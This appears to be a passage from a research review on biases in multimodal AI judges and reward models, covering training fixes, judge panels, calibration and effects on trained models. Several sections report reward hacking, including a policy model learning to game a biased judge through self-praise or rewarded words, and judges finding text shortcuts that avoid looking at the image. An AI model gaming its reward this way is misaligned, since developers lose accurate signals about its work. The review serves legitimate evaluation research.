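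| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 61.5% | 74.7% |

Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitation. But nearly half of the gain on VL-RewardBench also appeared when the model was rewarded only for the format of its output, a reward that carries no information about which response is better.

Training a model to answer questions about images doesn't have the same effect. ThinkLite-VL-7B, a version of the same base model trained to solve visual problems, scored 75.1% on the MathVista mathematics test, up from the base model's 67.8%. But as a judge, it scored 47.3% on VL-RewardBench, below the base model's 50.7%.

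Wang and colleagues do not report testing for position bias, length bias or image neglect. Discarding the written reasons removes GPT's arguments from the training data, but its preferences remain because GPT-4V's ratings produced most of the labels. If those labels favour longer responses, the reward does too.

Even the gain in agreement may overstate how good the judge is. The trained model was tested on choosing the best of 128 of its own answers to each problem in MathVision, another mathematics benchmark. It chose a correct answer for 44.1% of the problems, although at least one of the 128 answers was correct for 97.7% of them. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but Wang and colleagues point out that the preference benchmarks don't reveal the model's difficulty in picking correct answers.

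### Ranking responses with deliberate errors

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a model, Perception-Judge, to catch visual errors that a judge overlooks because the response reads well. For training data, the researchers took preferred responses from MMPR, an existing collection of preference pairs, and kept those that matched the known correct answer. A strong model then listed visible facts that each answer depended on, such as the number or colour of objects, and wrote two false versions of each response.

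Suppose a picture shows two shelves with three mugs on each, and the question is how many mugs there are. These invented responses illustrate the three versions:

- Correct: "Each of the two shelves holds three mugs, so there are 3 × 2 = 6."
- Visual error: "Each of the two shelves holds four mugs, so there are 4 × 2 = 8."
- Visual and reasoning errors: "Each of the two shelves holds five mugs, so there are 5 + 2 = 7."

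The false versions must match the correct one in format and level of detail but reach a wrong answer. The final training set has about 3,000 of these triplets.

During training, the judge scores all three responses without ties. Its reward depends on the order of the scores and is zero if the output has the wrong format.

| Order, from best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, visual error, both errors | 1 |
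| Correct, both errors, visual error | 2/3 |
| Visual error, correct, both errors | 2/3 |
| Visual error, both errors, correct | 1/3 |
| Both errors, correct, visual error | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, correct | 0 |

The judge loses a third of the reward for each pair of responses it puts in the wrong order. It can therefore average 5/6 of the full reward without looking at the image, by always putting the response with faulty reasoning last and guessing the order of the other two. The remaining sixth still matters in GRPO, because once every attempt at a triplet puts the faulty response last, only the order of the other two can make one attempt score higher than another.

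The researchers then repeated their earlier test with counterfactual pairs on the trained judge.

| Type of error | Flex-Judge-VL-7B | After Perception-Judge training |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the image | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Answered correctly but misjudged | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| All errors | 23.5% | 14.3% |

Errors of the second type fell by almost half, which accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. This pattern would make sense if the training taught the judge to use information it could already detect.

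In one published example, the question was which of two flasks had the higher concentration of green particles. The response gave counts of nine particles in one flask and seven in the other, and human annotators scored it 1 out of 5. An untrained judge repeated those counts and scored it 5. The trained judge counted nine and ten, and concluded that the response was wrong.

### Did the deliberate errors cause the improvement?

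The researchers trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B in three ways, using 10,000 examples each time, and compared each version's verdicts with human verdicts on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark.

| Training | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Pairs with deliberate errors | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Triplets with the ranking reward | 0.476 | 64.8% |

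Most of the improvement came with ordinary pairs. Replacing them with pairs containing deliberate errors raised the correlation by only 0.004, which is too little to credit to the new data. The published correlations also differ from the plain averages of the benchmark's 14 tasks. On those averages, ordinary pairs did slightly better, at 0.332 against 0.328.

The ranking reward looks more useful because it has the highest correlation on either calculation. But the ordinary pairs have no third response to rank, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking reward would work as well without deliberate visual errors.

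Average agreement would also barely show the benefit if the training mainly helps with subtle visual errors and few of the benchmark's pairs depend on one. The researchers don't report the most informative figure, the error rate on counterfactual pairs after training on ordinary pairs. If that rate were also around 14%, the deliberate errors would have added little, but if it stayed near 23%, they would be the likely cause of the improvement.

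Training made the judge worse at some tasks. On the "Diff." task, agreement on pairs without ties fell from 63.4% to 55.4% after training with ordinary pairs and to 49.4% after training with the ranking reward. A Perception-Judge based on Qwen3-VL-4B improved on the same task, from 77.6% to 81.5%, so the method doesn't always cause a decline.

### When training errors differ from real ones

The test pairs contain the same kind of deliberate error as the training triplets, so a judge could do well on them by learning to detect how the false responses were made instead of checking them against the image.

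Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, show how badly this can go wrong. They trained reward models, which score each response without an explanation, on three datasets. In POVID, a model inserted hallucinations into good answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected mistakes in real responses. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled responses from various models. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right response in held-out pairs from all three datasets.

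| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The model trained on POVID was perfect at finding inserted errors but no better than guessing on mistakes that people had corrected. A copy trained and tested without images still scored 99.5% on POVID, so it must have learned clues in the text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model could learn that unnecessary description marks the worse response, because the inserted hallucinations often came with descriptions that the question hadn't asked for.

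Perception-Judge's training data should be less vulnerable, because the false responses keep the original format and level of detail. But a model rewrote both false versions and not the correct one, which may have left other traces. Those could help the judge in the counterfactual test too. Running that test without the images would check for this, because a judge that relies on the image should then choose the correct response only about half the time.

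A second useful check would be to test the judges on natural mistakes. The MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark contains real responses, but both Perception-Judge and the judge trained on ordinary pairs improved on it.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The text can also contain clues other than deliberate errors. Without images, reward models still chose the right response in 85.4% of VLFeedback pairs and 85.5% of RLHF-V pairs, compared with 87.1% and 87.0% with images. Length explains only a little of this, since the text-only models remained highly accurate after the researchers balanced the test pairs so that longer responses were no more likely to be better.

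Li and colleagues reduce this reliance on text without rewriting the data. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. The text-only copy determines how much each pair counts in training the main one:

loss = −log(probability that the model assigns to the labelled preference)

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 80% to the correct preference in each of two pairs. If the text-only copy assigns 95% to the correct preference in the first pair, that pair's weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.22), or about 0.19. If the copy assigns only 30% in the second pair, the weight is 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.22), or about 0.84. The second pair counts more than four times as much because the text-only copy gives the wrong response a higher probability than the right one. The researchers discard the copy after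 training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. On new pairs from the training dataset, it fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. That pattern makes sense if the model had stopped using clues that work only within one dataset. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points when tested on other datasets.

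This is a cleaner comparison than the one for Perception-Judge, since the data and base model stay the same and only the weights change. Li and colleagues also measure the bias itself, using the text-only model to divide the test pairs:

text-shortcut gap = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

With ordinary training, this gap averaged 39.5 percentage points across the six combinations of training and test data, and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. The new weights reduced it in all six, so they reduced reliance on text and did not only improve accuracy in general.

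The method has been tested only on reward models that output a number, though the same weights could be applied to the pairs used to train a judge that explains its verdicts. To target another bias, the researchers propose, but haven't tested, replacing the text-only copy with a model that relies on that bias, such as one that sees only the image background.

### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

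Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce position bias in MJ1, the judge that writes observations and checks claims before scoring. The reward includes their swap test, in which the judge redoes only its evaluation and scores with the responses in the opposite order. The judge earns one point if its first verdict is correct, another if it still prefers the same response after the swap, and up to 0.2 points for correct formatting.

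| First verdict | Preference after the swap | Reward, excluding format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same response | 2 |
| Correct | Other response | 1 |
| Wrong | Same response | 1 |
| Wrong | Other response | 0 |

A judge that picks the worse response in both orders therefore earns as much as a position-biased judge that happens to be right in the first order. Because of the correctness point, a consistent judge earns more if it is also right. J1, an earlier text-only judge that inspired the method, gave its consistency reward only when both verdicts were correct.

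Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be better. A bias that large makes a judge right about 33 percentage points more often when the better response comes first than when it comes second, whatever the judge's overall accuracy. After the reward was added, the model chose the first and second responses almost equally often.

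However, these near-equal counts are weak evidence of how MJ1 would behave on new material, because they come from batches of training data rather than a separate test. Equal totals can also hide position bias, since a judge could favour the first response in some kinds of pair and the second in others. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, uses a better measure, the share of pairs in which the model chooses the same position after the responses are swapped. For UniRM, an existing reward model, that share was 29.9% on one benchmark and 10.4% on another.

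The swap also leaves the judge's observations and claims in place, so the reward wouldn't detect any influence the original order had on them. Judging the pair again from the beginning would be a stricter test.

On MMRB2, the trained judge agreed with human choices 77.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Training also raised agreement on sequences of mixed text and images from 57.3% to 73.5%, although the training data contained no examples of that task.

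The consistency reward's share of this gain is unknown. Kumar and colleagues first had the model imitate example judgments, then trained it with all parts of the reward together. They report no results for a model trained without the consistency reward, so most of the 18.5 points could have come from ordinary training on their 70,000 samples.

Studies of text-only judges offer a more direct comparison. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning improved a judge's consistency between the two response orders by 1.4 points, while training that also rewarded consistency improved it by 5.3. Training a reward model doesn't necessarily remove position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that one trained model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test with the responses in their original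 order and 29.6% with the order reversed. The paper's own judge gave stable results in both orders. It was trained with the responses in random order, which is simpler than adding a consistency reward, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of that choice.

A judge can give consistent verdicts without using the image, so the risk of "consistency theater" remains after training. Kumar and colleagues also note that the consistency reward adds no incentive to use the image when the text alone is enough to decide a pair. They tested the effect of wrong and blank images only before training, so it is unclear whether the trained judge neglects the image less than its base model does.

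### Testing the judge's rubric on a second model

Proxy-GRM targets a different problem. A judge that writes a rubric before its verdict may simply choose criteria that justify the response it already prefers. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, try to prevent this by giving the rubric to a second model, the proxy. The proxy sees the image, the question, both responses and the rubric, and the judge is rewarded if the proxy also reaches the right verdict:

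reward = verdict (+1 or −1) + proxy's verdict (+1 or −1) + 0.5 × format (1 or 0)

In the park bench example, a rubric that requires the name of the park could lead the proxy to choose the invented name, and the judge would lose a point. A rubric that penalizes claims about text that isn't visible would be more likely to earn the judge a point. The proxy is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained on 5,000 examples to follow rubrics, and it doesn't change during the judge's training.

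| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the proxy | 72.2% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| Trained with the proxy | 75.2% | 85.6% | 82.9% |

The gain on VL-RewardBench is about 38 of 1,247 pairs, but the other two benchmarks show almost no change. None of these results measures a bias directly. A first step would be to report "pair accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses this measure on two of the same benchmarks.

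Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics helped models other than the judge that wrote them. The table shows the accuracy of three models on VL-RewardBench with rubrics from different sources.

| Model using the rubric | Its own rubric | From the judge trained without the proxy | From the judge trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.9% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.3% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
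| Unified-Reward-SFT | 63.6% | 67.8% | 69.9% |

The trained judges' rubrics helped all three models, but ordinary training, without the proxy, accounted for between two-thirds and nearly all of the improvement.

A rubric can also pass the proxy's test without being useful, because the proxy sees the image and both responses and may reach the right verdict without the rubric. Qiu and colleagues found that giving the proxy further reinforcement learning lowered the VL-RewardBench score of the judge trained with it from 75.2% to 73.4%. They suggest that such a proxy learns to reach correct verdicts through unreliable reasoning, which makes its verdict a poor measure of the rubric's quality.

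The judge also writes the rubric after seeing both responses, so the criteria may hint at which one it prefers. The proxy tests only whether a rubric leads to the labelled answer, so it doesn't check whether the label or the rubric is fair. If the training labels favour detail, for example, a rubric that rewards detail will lead the proxy to the labelled answer and earn the judge a point.

### Do the gains extend to other biases?

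There is good evidence that agreement can improve on tasks outside the training data. MJ1 improved on mixed text and images, and Perception-Judge's scores for single responses came closer to human scores even though it was trained only to rank three responses. Neither result shows that training reduced a bias it didn't target. Perception-Judge's published tests don't measure whether it became less sensitive to length or position, and MJ1's don't cover length or informativeness bias.

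One reason for doubt is that removing one bias can leave a closely related one intact. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) had five open-weight judges choose the best of several generated images, then added images that the judge rated below the top two. The additions shouldn't affect the result, but adding fifty changed the winner 22 to 31 percentage points more often than chance variation would explain. For the two Qwen3-VL judges, the effect remained after the researchers averaged the results over different image orders, so position bias alone doesn't explain it. A reward for consistency when two responses swap places, like MJ1's, doesn't train a judge to ignore additional candidates.

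Li and colleagues' method is the most likely to reduce several biases at once. A text-only model can learn to favour length, detail, confident wording or any other feature of the text that predicts the labels, and the method then gives less weight to pairs where those features are enough to predict the label. But the method can correct only for features that sometimes predict the wrong label in the training data. If annotators nearly always preferred the more detailed response, even when the detail was false, the text-only model would rarely be wrong, and there would be few pairs from which the main model could learn not to favour detail.

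Researchers could test much of this with existing benchmarks. MM-JudgeBias would show whether Perception-Judge and MJ1 react more strongly than their base models to a missing or unrelated image, and Zou and colleagues' divided benchmark would show whether false detail still influences their judgments. Each comparison should include a judge trained for the same time on ordinary pairs, since the Perception-Judge experiment suggests that ordinary training can produce much of the apparent benefit.

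## Do several judges together cancel out each other's biases?

A panel of judges can cancel out only the biases its members don't share. Language models share many of their errors, so a panel rarely does much better than its best member. Most of the evidence comes from judges of text, and the few studies of multimodal panels don't measure whether bias falls.

Developers combine verdicts in three ways:

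| Practice | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Running one judge several times | Random variation | All of that judge's biases |
| Showing the responses in both orders | Position bias | Length bias, informativeness bias, self-preference, image neglect |
| Combining different models | Random variation and biases that the members don't share | Biases that most members share |

### Repeating a judge

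*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. The researchers ran several automatic graders of answers about images three times on the same 20 samples. One of them, MMHal, had an average score of 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points between runs. Averaging three independent runs would divide that deviation by √3, to 1.2 points. But if the grader scores everything five points too high, the average will also be five points too high.

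rDPO's median of three runs has the same limit, as does the voting over repeated runs that Hu and colleagues tried.

### Swapping the order

Order swapping works because position helps one response in the first run and the other in the second. Suppose that s is how strongly the judge prefers response A to response B on other grounds, and b is the bonus for standing first:

preference for A when A stands first = s + b

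preference for A when B stands first = s − b

average = s

The bonus cancels out if it is equally large in both orders. If the judge gives only a verdict, the two runs disagree whenever b is larger than the judge's other preference, and the developer can record a tie or discard the pair. MJ1's swap reward trains a judge towards consistency between the two orders. Swapping the order does not remove a preference for length, because that preference is part of s.

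Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in judges of text. In the order-swapping test, disagreement between the two runs counted as a tie. The table shows agreement with the benchmark labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order → both orders | LLMBar, one order → both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.7% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
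| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 66.5% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 68.0% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 68.2% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

The difference between the benchmarks comes largely from how they treat ties. People had labelled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, so a judge can get credit for calling a tie. In LLMBar, one response is always better, so every tie counts as an error. A judge that chooses by position would be right about half the time by luck, but it loses that credit when order swapping turns those verdicts into ties. The lower score doesn't mean the remaining verdicts are worse. Discarding the ties leaves a developer with fewer preference pairs but adds no wrong labels.

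Soumik also showed the judges two identical responses. The share of first choices exceeded the share of second choices by at most 0.04 for any judge, which suggests almost no position bias. But order still mattered when the responses differed. GPT-4o declared a tie in 4% of MT-Bench pairs when it judged them once, but ended up with ties in 21% after the swap. Opposite preferences in different pairs may have cancelled out in the average, as with MJ1's near-equal totals. Random variation may also explain some of the changed verdicts.

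### Higher agreement with more length bias

The strategy with the highest agreement on MT-Bench combined order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 58.0% to 69.5%. Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015.

Length bias did not fall with it. Soumik measured this bias on 50 pairs of responses, where one response in each pair was a wordier version of the other and added no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, so zero is ideal.

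| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Four of the five judges moved towards the longer response. With only 50 pairs, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly preferring longer responses. None of the strategies reduced length bias for every judge.

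Formatting had an even larger effect. When two responses had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, lists and other markdown formatting, with scores between 0.40 and 0.76 on the same kind of scale. Swapping the order of the responses changed these scores by at most 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning helped more, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. A panel of those four judges would be unlikely to cancel out a preference they all share.

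### The arithmetic of voting

The case for panels rests on independent errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right 90.1% of the time. But if all the judges erred on the same items, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, however many judges there were.

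Error correlation, ρ, describes where a panel lies between these cases. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give the following formula for K judges that each have an error rate of ε:

variance of the panel's average error = [ε(1 − ε) / K] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With independent errors, the second bracket is 1, and the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. Otherwise, the panel has the same variance as a smaller number of independent judges:

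effective votes = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would provide 1.81, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.44, or 2.27.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.44 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The study tested nine text judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four tasks. Three tasks concerned how statements relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another, and had 100 human labels per item. The fourth was RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs. Kohli also estimated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had erred independently.

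| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because a developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would on average. A panel can therefore protect against choosing a poor judge, even if it adds little to a good one.

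Doubtful labels could also make judges appear to err on the same items. This objection is plausible for MNLI, where people often disagree about the labels, but weaker for RewardBench, where the labels are more clear-cut and the correlation was even higher.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less similar. Two models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges' errors on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges make independent errors.

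Agreement among all nine judges also did not guarantee a correct answer. They agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

### Small judges, debate and different designs

Laddha and colleagues tested how well 16 small models could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, given the correct answer to each question. They then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the best five judges. The best panel scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%. The best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55% with a third as many calls as a panel.

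Debate did not help either. Three judges gave verdicts, then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. Every version did worse than its strongest member alone. The best debate was among three copies of Qwen3-4B and reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for a single copy. The best debate between different models fell 3.29 points short. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but wrong judge can lead a correct one to change its verdict, since a yes-or-no verdict gives the others little to examine. They note that debate may work better for open-ended judgments.

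A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes as ordinary language-model judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a text model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the smaller, cheaper language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the uncertainty cut-off chosen in hindsight.

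### Panels of multimodal judges

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) used a committee of vision-language judges to mark hallucinated passages in answers about images. The committee marked a passage if at least two judges did, and its entry ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese on correlation with the human annotations. Requiring three votes instead lowered the average correlation from 0.57 to 0.54. This comparison doesn't show how much the committee improved on a single judge.

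Disagreement between judges doesn't guarantee a good panel. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), four open-weight judges guessed which picture a clue referred to, as players do in the game Dixit. Pairs of judges chose the same picture 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and all four agreed in only 14% of the rounds with four valid votes. Yet the panel predicted human players' guesses less well than a simulation in which the judges and the players both responded to how clear each clue was.

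Neither study measures informativeness bias. Zou and colleagues' figures for single judges allow a rough calculation of what voting might do to it. If GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and Gemini 2.5 Flash voted on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, and their errors were independent within each group of pairs, the results would be:

| Judge | More informative answer better | Less informative answer better | Informativeness bias |
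|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 points |
| Majority of the three (calculated) | 91.9% | 23.5% | 68.4 points |

The panel would be more biased than any of its members. Voting strengthens whatever most judges tend to do, so it raises agreement where they are usually right and lowers it where they are usually wrong. On an evenly split benchmark, the panel would score about 58%, slightly below Gemini's 60%. Real errors are correlated, which would make the effect smaller but wouldn't turn the shared bias into an advantage.

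A panel should do better against self-preference, because each judge favours different responses. This only works if the judges are unrelated to one another and mostly unrelated to the models they judge. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other LLaVA models, so several LLaVA judges on a panel could outvote the rest.

Judges probably share some errors because they neglect the image and rely on the same misleading text. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, examined 1,632 errors by seven multimodal judges and found that without the image, the judge was still wrong in 61.5% of these cases.

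### Checking agreement against a reference

If judges can be wrong together, a developer can't rely on disagreement between them to find the verdicts that need checking. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) instead measure in advance how often the judges on a panel accept the same false claims. They tested three small text judges on short factual claims, some of which they had made false by changing a number or a name.

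All three judges accepted 15.9% of the false number claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For changed names, all three accepted only 3.1%, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

JuryProbe first runs the panel on a labelled sample. It flags the panel as risky if three conditions hold:

- The average correlation between the judges' false acceptances is above 0.15.
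- The judges unanimously accept false claims more than 1.5 times as often as independent errors would predict.
- A statistical test gives a probability below 5% that chance would produce so many unanimous errors.

If the panel is risky, the same judges recheck every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. In held-out tests, this reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. It needed 50% fewer calls with a reference for numbers, and 62% fewer for names, than checking every claim would.

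The method doesn't help with true claims that the panel wrongly rejects. The panel accepted only 58% to 64% of true claims with or without it, whereas checking every claim against a reference would have raised this to 100%. The quality of the reference also matters. With passages found by a simple keyword search, the share of false scientific claims the panel accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true ones it accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

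The improvement comes from the references. The risk test only determines whether to use them, and Zhou and Lin have not shown that it can reliably identify a safe panel on natural data. A multimodal version would need a source more trustworthy than the judges' own reading of the image, such as a description verified by people, because judges shown the same image again might repeat the same mistake.

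### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

Another approach is to learn a judge's errors from human labels and correct for them. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with CaLLM, which adjusts the judge's stated confidence that the first response is better. The judge's weights and prompt stay the same. For any group of pairs, the error to correct is:

group error = average of (human choice − judge's confidence)

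CaLLM corrects the gap between the judge's confidence and the human choice, which is 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. It does this separately at different levels of confidence. For example, if the judge is 80% confident in the longer response in a certain kind of pair, but people choose it only 60% of the time, CaLLM lowers the confidence to about 60%. If people chose it only 40% of the time, the verdict would flip to the shorter response.

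CaLLM looks for a judge's biases without needing a list of them. It converts the difference between the two responses into a set of numbers, then uses these and the judge's confidence to search for groups of comparisons where the judge is systematically wrong. The absence of such groups is called multicalibration.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of text preference pairs, leaving out any pairs used to fit the correction. The median calibration error fell by about 64% for groups based on position, 60% for those based on length and 46% for those based on whether a response came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points.

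The position figure probably overstates how much position bias fell. One alternative in the study averages the judge's confidence over both orders, which should remove the effect of position, but it reduced the position error by only about 36%. Most of the remaining error must have another cause, such as general overconfidence. Results on PKU, the largest dataset, support this. There, temperature scaling, which makes all of a judge's confidences more or less extreme by a single rule, achieved most of CaLLM's reduction in position error but little of its reduction in length error.

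| Method on PKU | Position error | Length error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3% | 22.5% |
| Average over both orders | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.6% | 19.8% |
| CaLLM | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| CaLLM, told which groups to correct | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The length result is therefore the stronger evidence that CaLLM corrects a specific bias. It also shows that naming a known bias helps, since doing so halved the remaining length error.

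CaLLM needs many human labels. On MT-Bench, which has 709 pairs compared with PKU's 73,900, it reduced the length error only from 16.2% to 13.5%. The correction also inherits any bias in those labels. For multimodal judges, the numbers describing each pair would have to reflect whether the responses match the image. Otherwise, CaLLM could learn that detail is often misleading, but not which details are false.

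## Does a less biased judge produce better-trained models?

A less biased judge can produce better-trained models, but the clearest evidence comes from text models. When researchers deliberately added a bias to a judge, the models trained on its scores usually got worse. Five multimodal studies report better models after training with an improved judge or labelling method. None shows that lower bias caused the improvement, and in two of them an unimproved judge produced most of the gain.

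### How a small preference grows

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 preference pairs where both answers are equally good but one is longer, an unbiased judge would pick the longer answer about 1,000 times. A judge with a slight length bias might pick it 1,200 times, or 60%. Someone who checked 20 of the biased judge's labels would find about 12 favoring the longer answer instead of 10, and would probably not notice the bias.

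DPO can turn this slight preference into a strong one. If the labels favour the longer answer in a share p of the pairs, and training continues until the model fits them exactly, then:

odds of a long answer after training = odds before × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The setting β controls how close training keeps the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the model initially writes long and short answers equally often. With β = 0.5, the value used in rDPO, the odds of a long answer become 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so 69% of its answers are long. With β = 0.1, the value used in RLAIF-V, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and 98% are long. Real training usually stops before this point, but it shifts the model in the same direction. A preference for unsupported detail would grow in the same way.

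Position bias does less damage here. A response's position in the prompt isn't a feature of the response, so if the order is random, the bias only makes the labels noisier, and the model can't learn to exploit it.

### Training with a deliberately biased judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how a known bias affects text models. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a rubric judge's scores, then repeated the training with a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The table shows the results for models trained on instruction-following tasks. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which another language model compares responses.

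| Training | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Ordinary training helped slightly on the instruction-following test, while training with any of the three biases left the model worse than it began. On health questions, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the problem, since the self-praising model scored highest there. The researchers suspect that its habits matched the preferences of the model that compared the answers.

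Reward hacking means exploiting a judge's faults to raise the reward without doing the task better. It began at about step 116 for the word bonus and step 478 for self-praise, and in two of the eight experiments it never did. The models generally began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. This suggests that models may learn to exploit informativeness bias quickly, because more detailed answers are often better. But the artificial bonus was large and easy to isolate, so a real judge's bias may have a weaker effect.

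### Hedging learned from judges

Multimodal evidence also suggests that models learn a judge's preferences. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added hedges such as "appears to be" and openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image" to 96 answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average, and each flagged one to three fewer answers as hallucinated.

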